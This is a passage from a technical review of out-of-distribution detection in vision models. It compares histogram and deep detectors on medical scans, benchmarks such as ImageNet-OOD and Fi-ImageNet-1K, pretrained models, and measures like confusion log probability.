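IHF with the nearest-neighbour distance had a mean FPR95 of about 25%. SVD was the best deep detector, at 31%, followed by MOOD-1 at 38%. G-ODIN was the best of the methods not designed for segmentation, at 59%. The Mahalanobis version of IHF did about as well as SVD. The table gives the FPR95 on eight of the thirteen tests.

| ID data | OOD test | IHF, nearest neighbour | SVD | MOOD-1 |
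|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | Other scanner | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Brain MRI | Glioblastoma | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Brain MRI | Simulated motion | 0% | 58% | 73% |
| Brain MRI | Noise in part of the scan | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| Chest CT | Head | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Chest CT | Abdomen | 51% | 13% | 56% |
| Chest CT | COVID-19 | 54% | 75% | 51% |
| Chest CT | Other scanner | 88% | 89% | 73% |

IHF's lead over SVD comes entirely from MRI, where IHF averaged 8% and SVD 21%. On CT the two were almost equal, at 43% and 42%, and MOOD-1 did better than both, at 36%. The lead also depends on the synthetic artefacts, because on the seven tests with real OOD scans IHF averaged 28% and SVD 25%. The study is therefore good evidence that deep detectors miss changes a histogram would catch, but weaker evidence that histograms are better detectors overall.

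Small differences in the MRI results mean little, because the ID test set has only about 80 scans and the 95% threshold depends on about four of the most unusual ones. The difference between 0% and 58% on simulated motion is far too large for the small test set to explain.

A likely reason CT and MRI differ is that CT has a fixed intensity scale, though Vasiliuk and colleagues do not establish the cause. Air measures about −1,000 Hounsfield units and water 0 on any properly calibrated CT scanner. MRI has no such scale, and the brightness of one tissue relative to another depends on the machine and its settings. Rescaling every scan's intensities to run from 0 to 1 cannot remove that variation in relative brightness.

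A histogram detects motion even though it ignores where voxels are, probably because motion leaves faint copies of the head in the dark area around it and mixes neighbouring tissues at their edges. Both effects change how many voxels have each brightness. Noise in one part of a scan leaves most voxels unchanged, which would explain why IHF accepted nearly half of those scans.

The range of intensities in step 1 may help explain the abdomen result. Most soft tissues differ by less than 100 Hounsfield units, or 6% of a range chosen for lungs, so a histogram can barely separate the liver from muscle. Some abdominal scans may also include the bottom of the lungs. SVD's features can respond to the shapes of organs as well as their brightness.

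Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest that the networks in deep detectors discard information about intensity, as the late layers of image classifiers do. The design of a score can also cause poor detection. The entropy score is zero, the most normal value possible, whenever the network finds no tumour. This is probably a large part of why its AUROC on healthy brains was only 15%.

### Detectable changes and harmful ones

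IHF can miss changes that badly harm segmentation while detecting ones that barely affect it. The Dice score, the usual measure of segmentation quality, runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct region to 1 for a perfect match. The network's average Dice score was 0.92 on ID brain scans and 0.91 on those with simulated motion, but IHF rejected all the scans with simulated motion. On CT scans from other scanners, the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, but IHF accepted 88% of them.

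The benchmark also rewards detectors for rejecting scans of healthy brains, even though the segmentation network often correctly marks nothing in them. Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that rejecting a correct answer should count as a mistake.

The same group addressed this in a second paper, *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023). It proposes a measure called Expected Performance Drop, which weights each scan by how much the segmentation gets worse. The measure does not require a strict division into ID and OOD, so it penalizes a detector only slightly for missing a harmless change.

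### An earlier result that was nearly perfect

An earlier preprint by the same researchers, *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2022), reported much better results for histograms, with an average AUROC of 99.7% over eleven tests. On chest CT from other scanners it reported 99.4%, but the later paper gives 73% for the same pair of datasets.

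Neither paper explains the drop. Principal component analysis, which the first version lacked, may have caused it. Without this step, the Mahalanobis distance gives very large weight to directions in which the training histograms hardly vary, and these may have held subtle traces of the scanner. However, the results changed little when Vasiliuk and colleagues adjusted how much variance they kept, so the cause remains unclear. The lower figure is safer to rely on because it comes from the later, published study.

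### Using simple detectors to expose trivial cues

Vasiliuk and colleagues also use IHF to check the benchmark itself. If IHF detects every OOD scan in a test, a detector can pass that test using intensity differences alone, whatever the test was meant to measure. A detector that relied only on intensity would score well on a benchmark made entirely of such tests, but its score would be little evidence of how well it handles other changes.

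Their second check, which is even simpler, counts the voxels that the segmentation network marks as tumour and flags a scan if this volume is unusually small or large compared with ID scans. This detector had an FPR95 of 0% on healthy brains and 1% on glioblastoma. Every ID scan contains a schwannoma, so a scan in which the network finds none is unusual. On brain scans from another scanner, which do show schwannomas, the same detector accepted 74% of scans as ID.

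Vasiliuk and colleagues then checked whether the deep detectors succeed and fail on the same tests as the simple ones. They used the Fechner correlation, which measures how often two detectors both do better or both do worse than their own averages. SVD and the volume detector had a correlation of 0.54, meaning they agreed on 10 of the 13 tests. The researchers take this as a sign that SVD may fail on new data when the predicted volume hardly changes. The evidence is weak, because two unrelated detectors would agree on at least 10 tests about 5% of the time by chance, and comparing several detectors makes such a result more likely.

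The researchers also warn that two datasets may differ in ways other than the one the test is named for. The healthy brain scans, for example, were made on other manufacturers' machines and without the contrast agent used for the ID scans, so a perfect score on this test does not show that a detector can recognise a healthy brain. For glioblastoma, they reduced the problem by choosing scans from the same scanner model as the ID data. IHF still separated the two sets perfectly. This could reflect the tumours or a difference in how the two hospitals made or processed their scans.

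Processing can leave clear marks in a histogram. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes a spike at one brightness level in every brain scan of a challenge dataset, caused by the edge of the mask that removes everything outside the brain. The paper's detector looks for such spikes because a patch of uniform brightness pasted into a scan produces one. It flags a bin that exceeds the training average by more than four standard deviations. It never flagged the spike from the mask, because that spike varied so much between training scans.

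Frolova and colleagues showed that a histogram can reveal a scan's origin. The healthy brain scans come from six combinations of manufacturer and scanning protocol, and a classifier trained on labelled histograms from all six identified the correct combination with 98.9% accuracy.

Vasiliuk and colleagues call for benchmarks that control each source of change separately. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patient survival, moves toward this by dividing CT scans into ID and OOD by recorded settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current.

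### OpenMIBOOD and the layers its best detector uses

IHF works directly on the image, before any network layer. If the histogram succeeds because medical datasets differ in low-level appearance, detectors that use early layers should also do well. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this from 24 post-hoc detectors and 14 datasets. It uses three classification tasks: recognising dividing cells in microscope images of tumour tissue, identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and telling MRI scans of healthy brains from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.

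The near-OOD sets include other cancers, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives the average AUROC on these sets for six detectors.

| Detector | Layers used | Tissue | Surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | All intermediate layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| ViM | Second-to-last layer and outputs | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
| Residual | Second-to-last layer | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% |
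| Mahalanobis | Second-to-last layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| KNN | Second-to-last layer | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |
| MSP | Outputs | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |

The full version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which combines distances from many layers, ranks first. Residual, which ranks third overall, is ViM without the classifier's outputs. Of the top four detectors, only the first uses early layers.

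The tissue images come from several laboratories, and two of the OOD cancers were photographed at the same institute as the ID images, with the same scanner and stain. The multi-layer detector's AUROC was 71.5% and 73.8% on these two, and about 99% on the other five OOD groups, which differ in scanner or staining as well as cell type. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the detector's success comes from changes in appearance, which early layers pick up. They note that this agrees with the histogram results of Vasiliuk and colleagues, and describe the detector's scores as potentially misleading.

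The comparison also favours the multi-layer detector because a logistic regression sets its layer weights using OOD validation images from the same datasets as the test images. The other detectors could use these validation images only to choose a few settings. Even the multi-layer detector's scores of 71.5% and 73.8% on those two cancers, the best of all 24 detectors, may therefore overstate how well it would recognise an unfamiliar cancer without such validation images.

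Gutbrod and colleagues did not test a pixel statistic, though they suggest that comparing the input images directly could complement deep detectors. A colour histogram might well separate the five groups with a different scanner or stain, but these results don't show how it would do on the other two groups.

MSP scored poorly because the surgery classifier was more confident when it mislabelled OOD images as a grasper, a common gripping instrument, than when it gave ID images that label. Among images labelled "grasper", its average confidence was 94% for robotic surgery on pigs and 79% for ID images. The classifier had apparently come to use "grasper" for any instrument that did not clearly match another class.

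Feature-based detectors ranked higher on these medical images than on ImageNet, where output-based detectors did comparatively better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and so form tighter clusters in feature space, but they did not test this. Settings chosen on ordinary photographs may not transfer to medical images, so *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), which compares detectors on OpenMIBOOD, OpenOOD and ICONIC-444, tunes them separately for each benchmark.

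Early layers do not help with every change in appearance. The multi-layer detector performed poorly on surgery images with moderate smoke. The smoke often lies away from the instruments, and Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognise instruments encodes little about the rest of the image.

### Red ink and black ink on photographs of skin

The features a network has learned to use can also affect which colours a detector detects. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tests 40 detectors on images with foreign objects or marks, called artefacts. In the main experiment, a network learns to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. The OOD photographs contain pen marks or colour charts. The lesions, which are the region of interest, are reddish brown on average.

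The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. It was 77% for red ink and 64% for green, purple and black ink together. This contradicts the common assumption that images become easier to detect as they become less like the training data. The missed images matter in practice because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink.

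The ink comparison alone is weak evidence, because only 22 photographs had red ink and no other colour, and they might also differ from the rest in some other way. To rule this out, the researchers recoloured the charts, of which there were many more. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%, and giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. Colour therefore has an effect of its own, but the effect is much smaller for charts than in the ink comparison.

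In an experiment with chest X-rays, researchers changed the region of interest instead. They trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, with an average AUROC difference of 6.3%. After they trained the network on images with artificially darkened hearts, the detector found dark squares more easily, with a difference of 4.3%.

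Detectors based on a network's hidden features were affected most. On the skin photographs, their AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for artefacts of dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points for detectors based on the outputs or the second-to-last layer. The researchers' explanation is that changes in an artefact's colour tend to lie along the directions in which features vary most among training images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to deviations in those directions.

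The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. The study reports the best layer for each kind of artefact, and finding that layer requires OOD images. With some other layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to artefact colour narrowed the gap between colours for several detectors. The researchers found those directions using colour charts and tested the method on ink, so it transferred to a new artefact, but it still needed examples of artefacts in different colours.

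## New ImageNet classes: what remains when image style is held constant

The medical tests mix new content with new scanners, stains and hospitals, so a high score on them may reflect appearance alone. To avoid this problem, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built *ImageNet-OOD* from ordinary photographs. It contains 31,807 images of 637 classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, the usual training set of a thousand classes. Both sets come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and went through the same collection process, so they should differ mainly in content.

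### Choosing classes that are really new

Many classes that are missing from ImageNet-1K by name still overlap with it. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. The researchers removed four kinds of candidate:

- Classes above or below a training class in the tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go because its images include ice cream, which is a training class.
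- Organisms, because WordNet classifies living things inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains images of cattle, a training class, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
- Classes that fall inside a broader category the classifier may have learned. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as a familiar animal that looks different, which would make it a covariate shift.
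- Classes that look like a training class. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin in a photograph, and nearly all images of an "aqualung" show a scuba diver, which is a training class.

People had to look at the images to apply the last rule. Comparing all 5,074 classes left after the first two rules with every training class would have meant about five million comparisons, so the researchers compared training classes only with their "sisters", which share a direct parent in the tree, as the microwave and the coffee maker do. This left 13,831 pairs. Selecting the classes took 20 hours, and a final review for mislabelled images took another six.

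These rules make the new classes cleaner but less varied. The final list includes tools, dishes, fruits, boats and a few occupations, but no animals. The dataset therefore can't be used to test how well a detector notices an unfamiliar snake or breed of dog, a task Ahmed and Courville found difficult.

### Newer detectors barely improve on MSP

The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For comparison, they used OpenImage-O, which also contains new classes but comes from a different photograph collection. The table gives the average AUROC. Max-Logit is the classifier's largest output before the softmax function, and Max-Cosine is a variant that ignores vector lengths. ASH-B removes the smaller activations in a late layer.

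| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but no detector beats MSP by more than 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. Among the images on which the newer detectors disagreed most with MSP, ViM tended to flag those that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to flag those that contain text. OpenImage-O has more images in an unusual style than ImageNet-OOD does, so part of the newer detectors' lead on OpenImage-O probably comes from style.

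Max-Logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD doesn't come from recognising new classes better either. If a classifier labels a share a of the ID images correctly, the AUROC splits into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correctly classified ID vs OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified ID vs OOD)

MSP scores 86.9% at separating new-class images from ID images the classifier gets right, and 54.7% at separating them from ID images it gets wrong. Max-Logit scores 86.3% and 61.8%. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, which is typical of a ResNet-50, the overall scores are 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for Max-Logit. Max-Logit is ahead only because it accepts more of the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. That is useful for collecting pictures of new classes, but not for preventing mistakes. When misclassified ID images also count as images to reject, MSP leads Max-Logit by 86.9% to 84.1%.

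### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar style

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. If detectors should flag only new classes, these images count as ID. But with ImageNet-R as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD, the AUROC was 48.0% for MSP, 38.9% for Energy and 36.9% for KNN. All three are below 50%, so more often than not, the detectors gave a rendition of a familiar object a higher OOD score than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

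A possible explanation is that drawings are simply further from the training photographs. To check this, the researchers measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network that had learned from other photographs without labels. They divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances, computed the AUROC of each group against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a straight line:

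AUROC = α + β × distance

For Energy, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for ViM and ReAct did not overlap either, but those for MSP did. So at a similar visual distance, the newer detectors respond more strongly to a change of style than to a new class. The size of the gap is less certain, because α describes an image at distance zero and the two lines may not be parallel. The result also depends on how well the separate network's features measure visual distance.

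Because of this sensitivity to style, detectors also reject many images that the classifier labels correctly. With the threshold set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejected 18% of the correctly classified images in ImageNet-1K and 42% of those in ImageNet-R. For ViM, the figures were 22% and 69%.

The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's confidence that it was an ostrich barely changed, from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, all four detectors tested ranked the picture as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After it, that figure fell to 95.3% for MSP, 83.7% for Energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. This is only one picture, but it illustrates how a small change in framing can shift a detector's ranking while barely affecting the classifier's confidence.

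### Detectors on untrained networks

To test which of these shifts a detector can find without learned features, the researchers applied seven detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about objects, but their random filters still respond to edges, contrast and noise, so a detector built on one is close to a simple statistic.

They used ImageNet-OOD, ImageNet-R, and ImageNet images with the most severe blur and noise from ImageNet-C, a standard set of damaged images. The results differed by type of shift:

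| Test images | AUROC on untrained networks |
|---|---|
| Blurred ImageNet images | above 50%, so scored as OOD |
| Noisy ImageNet images | below 50%, so scored as ID |
| ImageNet-R renditions | mostly below 50%, so scored as ID |
| ImageNet-OOD, new classes | close to 50% |

The pattern also appeared on two other designs, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, with ViM on DenseNet-121 as an exception.

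An AUROC well below 50% is also evidence of a detectable difference, as with the small files of house numbers. Noise probably strengthens the random filters' responses, and blur probably weakens them. Energy and Max-Logit treat large outputs as a sign of an ID image, which would explain why noisy images looked normal.

The researchers see these results as a failure of the detectors. They argue that nothing is in-distribution for an untrained network, so every dataset should score 50%. This argument is convincing for MSP, which uses only the network's outputs, but less so for ViM, which learns the main directions of the features from ID images. Such a detector uses ID data even when the network is untrained, so distinguishing blurred images from ID images would not be a failure.

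On the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, MSP averages 79.8% with trained networks, while detectors on untrained networks score near chance, so nearly all of MSP's success comes from what the networks learned. Pixel colours also perform near chance on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, though IS-OOD, a benchmark that grades images by how far they have shifted, reaches a different conclusion about semantic shift. A better pixel statistic might still find some difference, since the random filters in untrained networks are only one way to summarise an image.

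### What a classifier's features leave out

Learned features make new classes detectable, but classifiers aren't directly trained to represent novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* develops this objection, arguing that neither feature-based nor output-based detectors directly measure whether an image came from a different distribution. Detectors that use feature distances measure whether the image's features are unusual for the network, while those that use outputs measure whether the network's prediction among the known classes is uncertain.

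In a small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network learned to separate CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy. When the researchers showed it dogs, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network could separate the training classes without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, because whiskers and fur are enough to tell a cat from a truck. Another network, trained on automobiles and trucks, confidently labelled many dogs as trucks.

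The researchers also estimated how much of the error on ImageNet comes from missing information. They trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD images using their features, then tested it on held-out images. Even this "oracle" made many mistakes on ImageNet-OOD. They call its remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear detector could do better. Mahalanobis distance, for instance, depends on squares of the features and can use differences in spread that a linear classifier misses.

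A second source of error is that useful differences are lost among irrelevant ones, so the earlier problem of the 100 weak signals also occurs in a real network. The researchers applied principal component analysis to ID and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions that gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average over four networks. But directions selected for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

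Detectors that use the classifier's outputs have a different problem, because a good classifier should be uncertain about the many ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. These detectors separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also did no better than chance on striped textures, because classifiers labeled the textures with high confidence.

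Valdenegro-Toro's warning about training on OOD images also applies to an explicit "other" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other". It failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Detection through a classifier can fail, but the argument doesn't show that it usually does. MSP scores 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD, well above chance. A network that must separate a thousand classes needs many more features than one that separates three, and some of those features also distinguish new classes.

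### Gains from large pretrained models

If the problem is missing features, training on more varied images should help. In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan showed that large pretrained transformers could separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 much better, and researchers have since moved on to larger models and ImageNet's thousand classes.

Detection improved with DINOv2, a family of networks trained without labels on 142 million images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the best of four output-based scores had an FPR95 of 77.4% on ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model. Even with DINOv2, the linear oracle's AUROC stayed below 95%, and ordinary detectors did worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that pretrained models beat ImageNet-trained ones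 by a large margin. In one of its tests with fine-grained classes, DINOv2 with KNN had an FPR95 of 17.23%, and CLIP had 29.87%.

A dataset from September 2026 gives a much less favourable result. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for new classes in ImageNet-1K's validation set, where they occur because of labelling errors. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators checked each of these using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar training classes, and a third joined them to resolve disagreements.

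They confirmed 655 images from 522 new classes. Another 962 turned out to show a training class, and the rest were too ambiguous to use. One confirmed image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Because the OOD images went through exactly the same selection as the ID images, a detector can rely on style even less than in ImageNet-OOD.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised networks with 21 detectors. The best combination, using the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3, still had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Sampling error could shift this figure by up to about four percentage points because there were only 655 images, but that is small compared with the error rate.

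### Whether pretrained models have already seen the new classes

A class missing from ImageNet-1K can still be in a model's pretraining data. Every ImageNet-OOD image comes from ImageNet-21K, so models pretrained on ImageNet-21K have already been trained on the ImageNet-OOD classes. In a comparison of 54 models, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD is much higher for these models, while their accuracy on familiar classes is almost unchanged.

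We can use the two datasets of new classes to estimate how much this matters. The table combines FPR95 figures from the two studies. EVA02-L is a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K labels and then on ImageNet-1K labels.

| Network | Earlier training data | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2, largest model | 142 million unlabelled images | 44.8% | 68.7% |
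| EVA02-L | ImageNet-21K with labels | 18.8% | 65.0% |

The datasets are about equally hard for the ResNet-50, but for EVA02-L, Fi-ImageNet-1K is more than three times as hard as ImageNet-OOD by this measure, as one would expect if EVA02-L had already learned many of the ImageNet-OOD classes by name. The comparison is rough because the first two ImageNet-OOD figures use the best of four scores and the others use the best of 21.

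Prior exposure to labels can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2, which was trained without labels, shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Fi-ImageNet-1K is also difficult because it consists of images that people once mistakenly gave an ImageNet-1K label. More than half show a close relative of the class they were mistaken for. Similar mistakes may remain in the training set, in which case the networks have learned to make them.

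Another possibility, suggested by Rozumnyi and colleagues, is that ImageNet-OOD still contains some covariate shift because its images did not go through the final selection for ImageNet-1K. Scores on untrained networks were near chance, so any such difference is subtle. Neither group tested a pixel statistic, which would have been a more direct check.

Whether prior exposure counts as cheating depends on the purpose. It spoils a test of whether a method can recognise real novelty, but it is useful when deploying a thousand-class classifier if the underlying model was trained on the kinds of other objects that will actually turn up.

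Vision-language models such as CLIP can use this knowledge directly, because they compare an image with written class names. NegLabel, a detector for such models, adds a list of "negative" names that are not ID classes. Let h be the image's feature vector and t that of a name, both scaled to length one. The similarity and the score are

a(x, t) = exp(h · t / 0.01)

s(x) = Σ a(x, ID names) / [Σ a(x, ID names) + Σ a(x, negative names)]

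A low score s indicates an anomalous image. Suppose h · t is 0.30 for "electric ray" and 0.35 for "Denison barb", and all other names are negligible. The similarity for "Denison barb" is then exp(5) ≈ 148 times that for "electric ray", so s is 1/149, or 0.7%. If "Denison barb" is not on the list, s is close to 100% and the image is classified as ID.

The list of names makes an enormous difference on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The table gives the FPR95 for SigLIP2-g, the best of eight vision-language models tested.

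| Negative names | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best other score) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet, chosen to be far from the ID classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of ID classes, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the OOD classes | 6.0% |

The last row isn't a usable detector, since it requires knowing the new classes in advance. But it shows that the model's features already contain most of the information needed. The missing information is which alternatives to consider, just as the Mahalanobis detector lacked information about which directions to use.

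Pretraining helps less with specialised images. Krumpl and colleagues applied three CLIP-based detectors to the almond task in ICONIC-444 and found that they generally did worse than dedicated detectors. They conclude that such models inevitably fail on specialised data outside their training distribution. Results from one version of CLIP on one task are weak evidence that failure is inevitable, but few captions on the web would help a model distinguish one kind of almond from another.

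### How training choices change detection

Networks with the same design and training data can still differ in how well they support detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with different methods. It tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, ranging from closely related new classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

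More accurate classifiers were also better at detection, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. The paper describes this as a rise followed by a fall, and near-OOD classes show the same shape. But a correlation of −0.08 is very weak, so above that level extra accuracy brought no benefit on average but did little harm.

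Some training methods clearly hurt particular detectors. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Both tend to raise accuracy, but they also narrow the range of the classifier's largest outputs and compress its features, which makes ID and OOD images overlap more. ReAct and SCALE, which modify the late activations, declined most because they work best with the activation patterns that the original training method produces. Gram matrices lost only 1.74 points on average compared with the original network.

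The choice of training method matters less for new classes than for easier OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the match between network and detector explained 21%. When they left out the near-OOD datasets, the match explained 33%. All the detectors struggle with closely related classes, so their results differ less and training has less effect on those differences.

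This also affects how to interpret the study's overall ranking, in which SCALE came first and the Gram detector second. Two of the ranking's four categories consist of digits, clothing and synthetic images, most of which a pixel statistic could probably detect. The Gram detector's consistency is useful in practice, but its second place is weak evidence that it is among the best at detecting new classes.

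Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on example OOD images, has a sharper trade-off. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, it helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most OOD datasets with new content, though not MNIST digits. But it reduced the network's accuracy on familiar classes in an altered style by more than 10%.

The best detector for near-OOD classes also depends on the type of network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors on smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD data. With fine-tuned transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector cannot be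 reconstructed from the main directions in feature space.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that these rankings were related to neural collapse, and used eight measurements of it to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network without any OOD images. When they trained the predictor on one network design and applied it to another, the gap between the shortlist and the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. However, they judged each shortlist by its best detector, and an engineer without OOD images would still have to guess which one that is.

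## Grading test images by how far they have shifted

Some new classes labeled near-OOD resemble the familiar classes much more than others do. For example, ImageNet-1K includes the monarch butterfly. A photograph of a viceroy, another species with almost identical wings, is much more likely to be mistaken for a known class than a photograph of a gasket. Several research groups have therefore replaced the near and far labels with scales, but these measure different things and don't always agree.

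### Confusion log probability

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure the similarity of two datasets by how often a classifier trained on both confuses them. Their confusion log probability (CLP) takes three steps:

1. Combine the ID and OOD training images, and train several classifiers to recognise all the classes of both datasets. Winkens and colleagues use five ResNet-34 networks.
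2. For each OOD test image x, average the probability of each class k over the N networks:

c_k(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ(k | x)

3. Add up these probabilities over the ID classes, average the totals over the n test images, and take the natural logarithm:

CLP = log [(1/n) Σₓ Σ_k c_k(x)], with k running over the ID classes only

A score near zero means the networks misclassify most OOD images as ID, and a very negative score means they rarely do.

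Suppose networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together give the ten CIFAR-10 classes a total probability of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 on three photographs of leopards. The average is 0.15, so the CLP is log 0.15 ≈ −1.9. If the totals for three oranges are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, the CLP is log 0.002 ≈ −6.2. Leopards are nearer to CIFAR-10 because it contains cats and dogs but nothing like an orange.

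Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, computed the score for ten dataset pairs using three ResNet-18 networks. They score each ID class separately and report the lowest and highest scores, so their figures are lower than the summed score would be. The table's fourth column converts their ranges into limits on the total probability of all ID classes. The last column gives their AUROC for a Mahalanobis detector on an ordinary classifier.

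| ID data | OOD data | CLP per ID class | Total probability of ID classes | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −4.80 to −3.53 | 10% to 27% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −7.25 to −6.27 | 0.8% to 1.8% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −7.74 to −4.94 | 5% to 71% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −9.08 to −7.52 | 1.2% to 5.4% | 85.8% |
| K-MNIST | MNIST | −6.87 to −6.03 | 1.2% to 2.3% | 97.3% |
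| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | −7.43 to −7.23 | 0.6% to 0.7% | 92.1% |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the networks mistake CIFAR-100 images for ID data at least five times as often as they mistake house numbers for it. But scores per class are not comparable between ID datasets with different numbers of classes, because spreading the same total probability over 100 classes instead of ten lowers each score by log 10 ≈ 2.3. Keshtmand and colleagues also chose their boundary between near and far, −6.5, by hand. The range for CIFAR-10 and house numbers crosses it, although they treat that pair as far.

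OOD images can be hard to detect even when their CLP is low. Of the six greyscale pairs that Keshtmand and colleagues tested, Fashion-MNIST with MNIST as OOD had the lowest CLP range, but the Mahalanobis detector did worst on it. The detector did better on K-MNIST with MNIST, which had the highest range. The likely reason is that the classifiers used to compute CLP, unlike the detector, were trained on OOD images.

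CLP also mixes differences in content with differences in appearance. Networks trained on the faulty resized LSUN images could learn to recognise them by their noise, and the images would then score as far from CIFAR-10 regardless of what they show.

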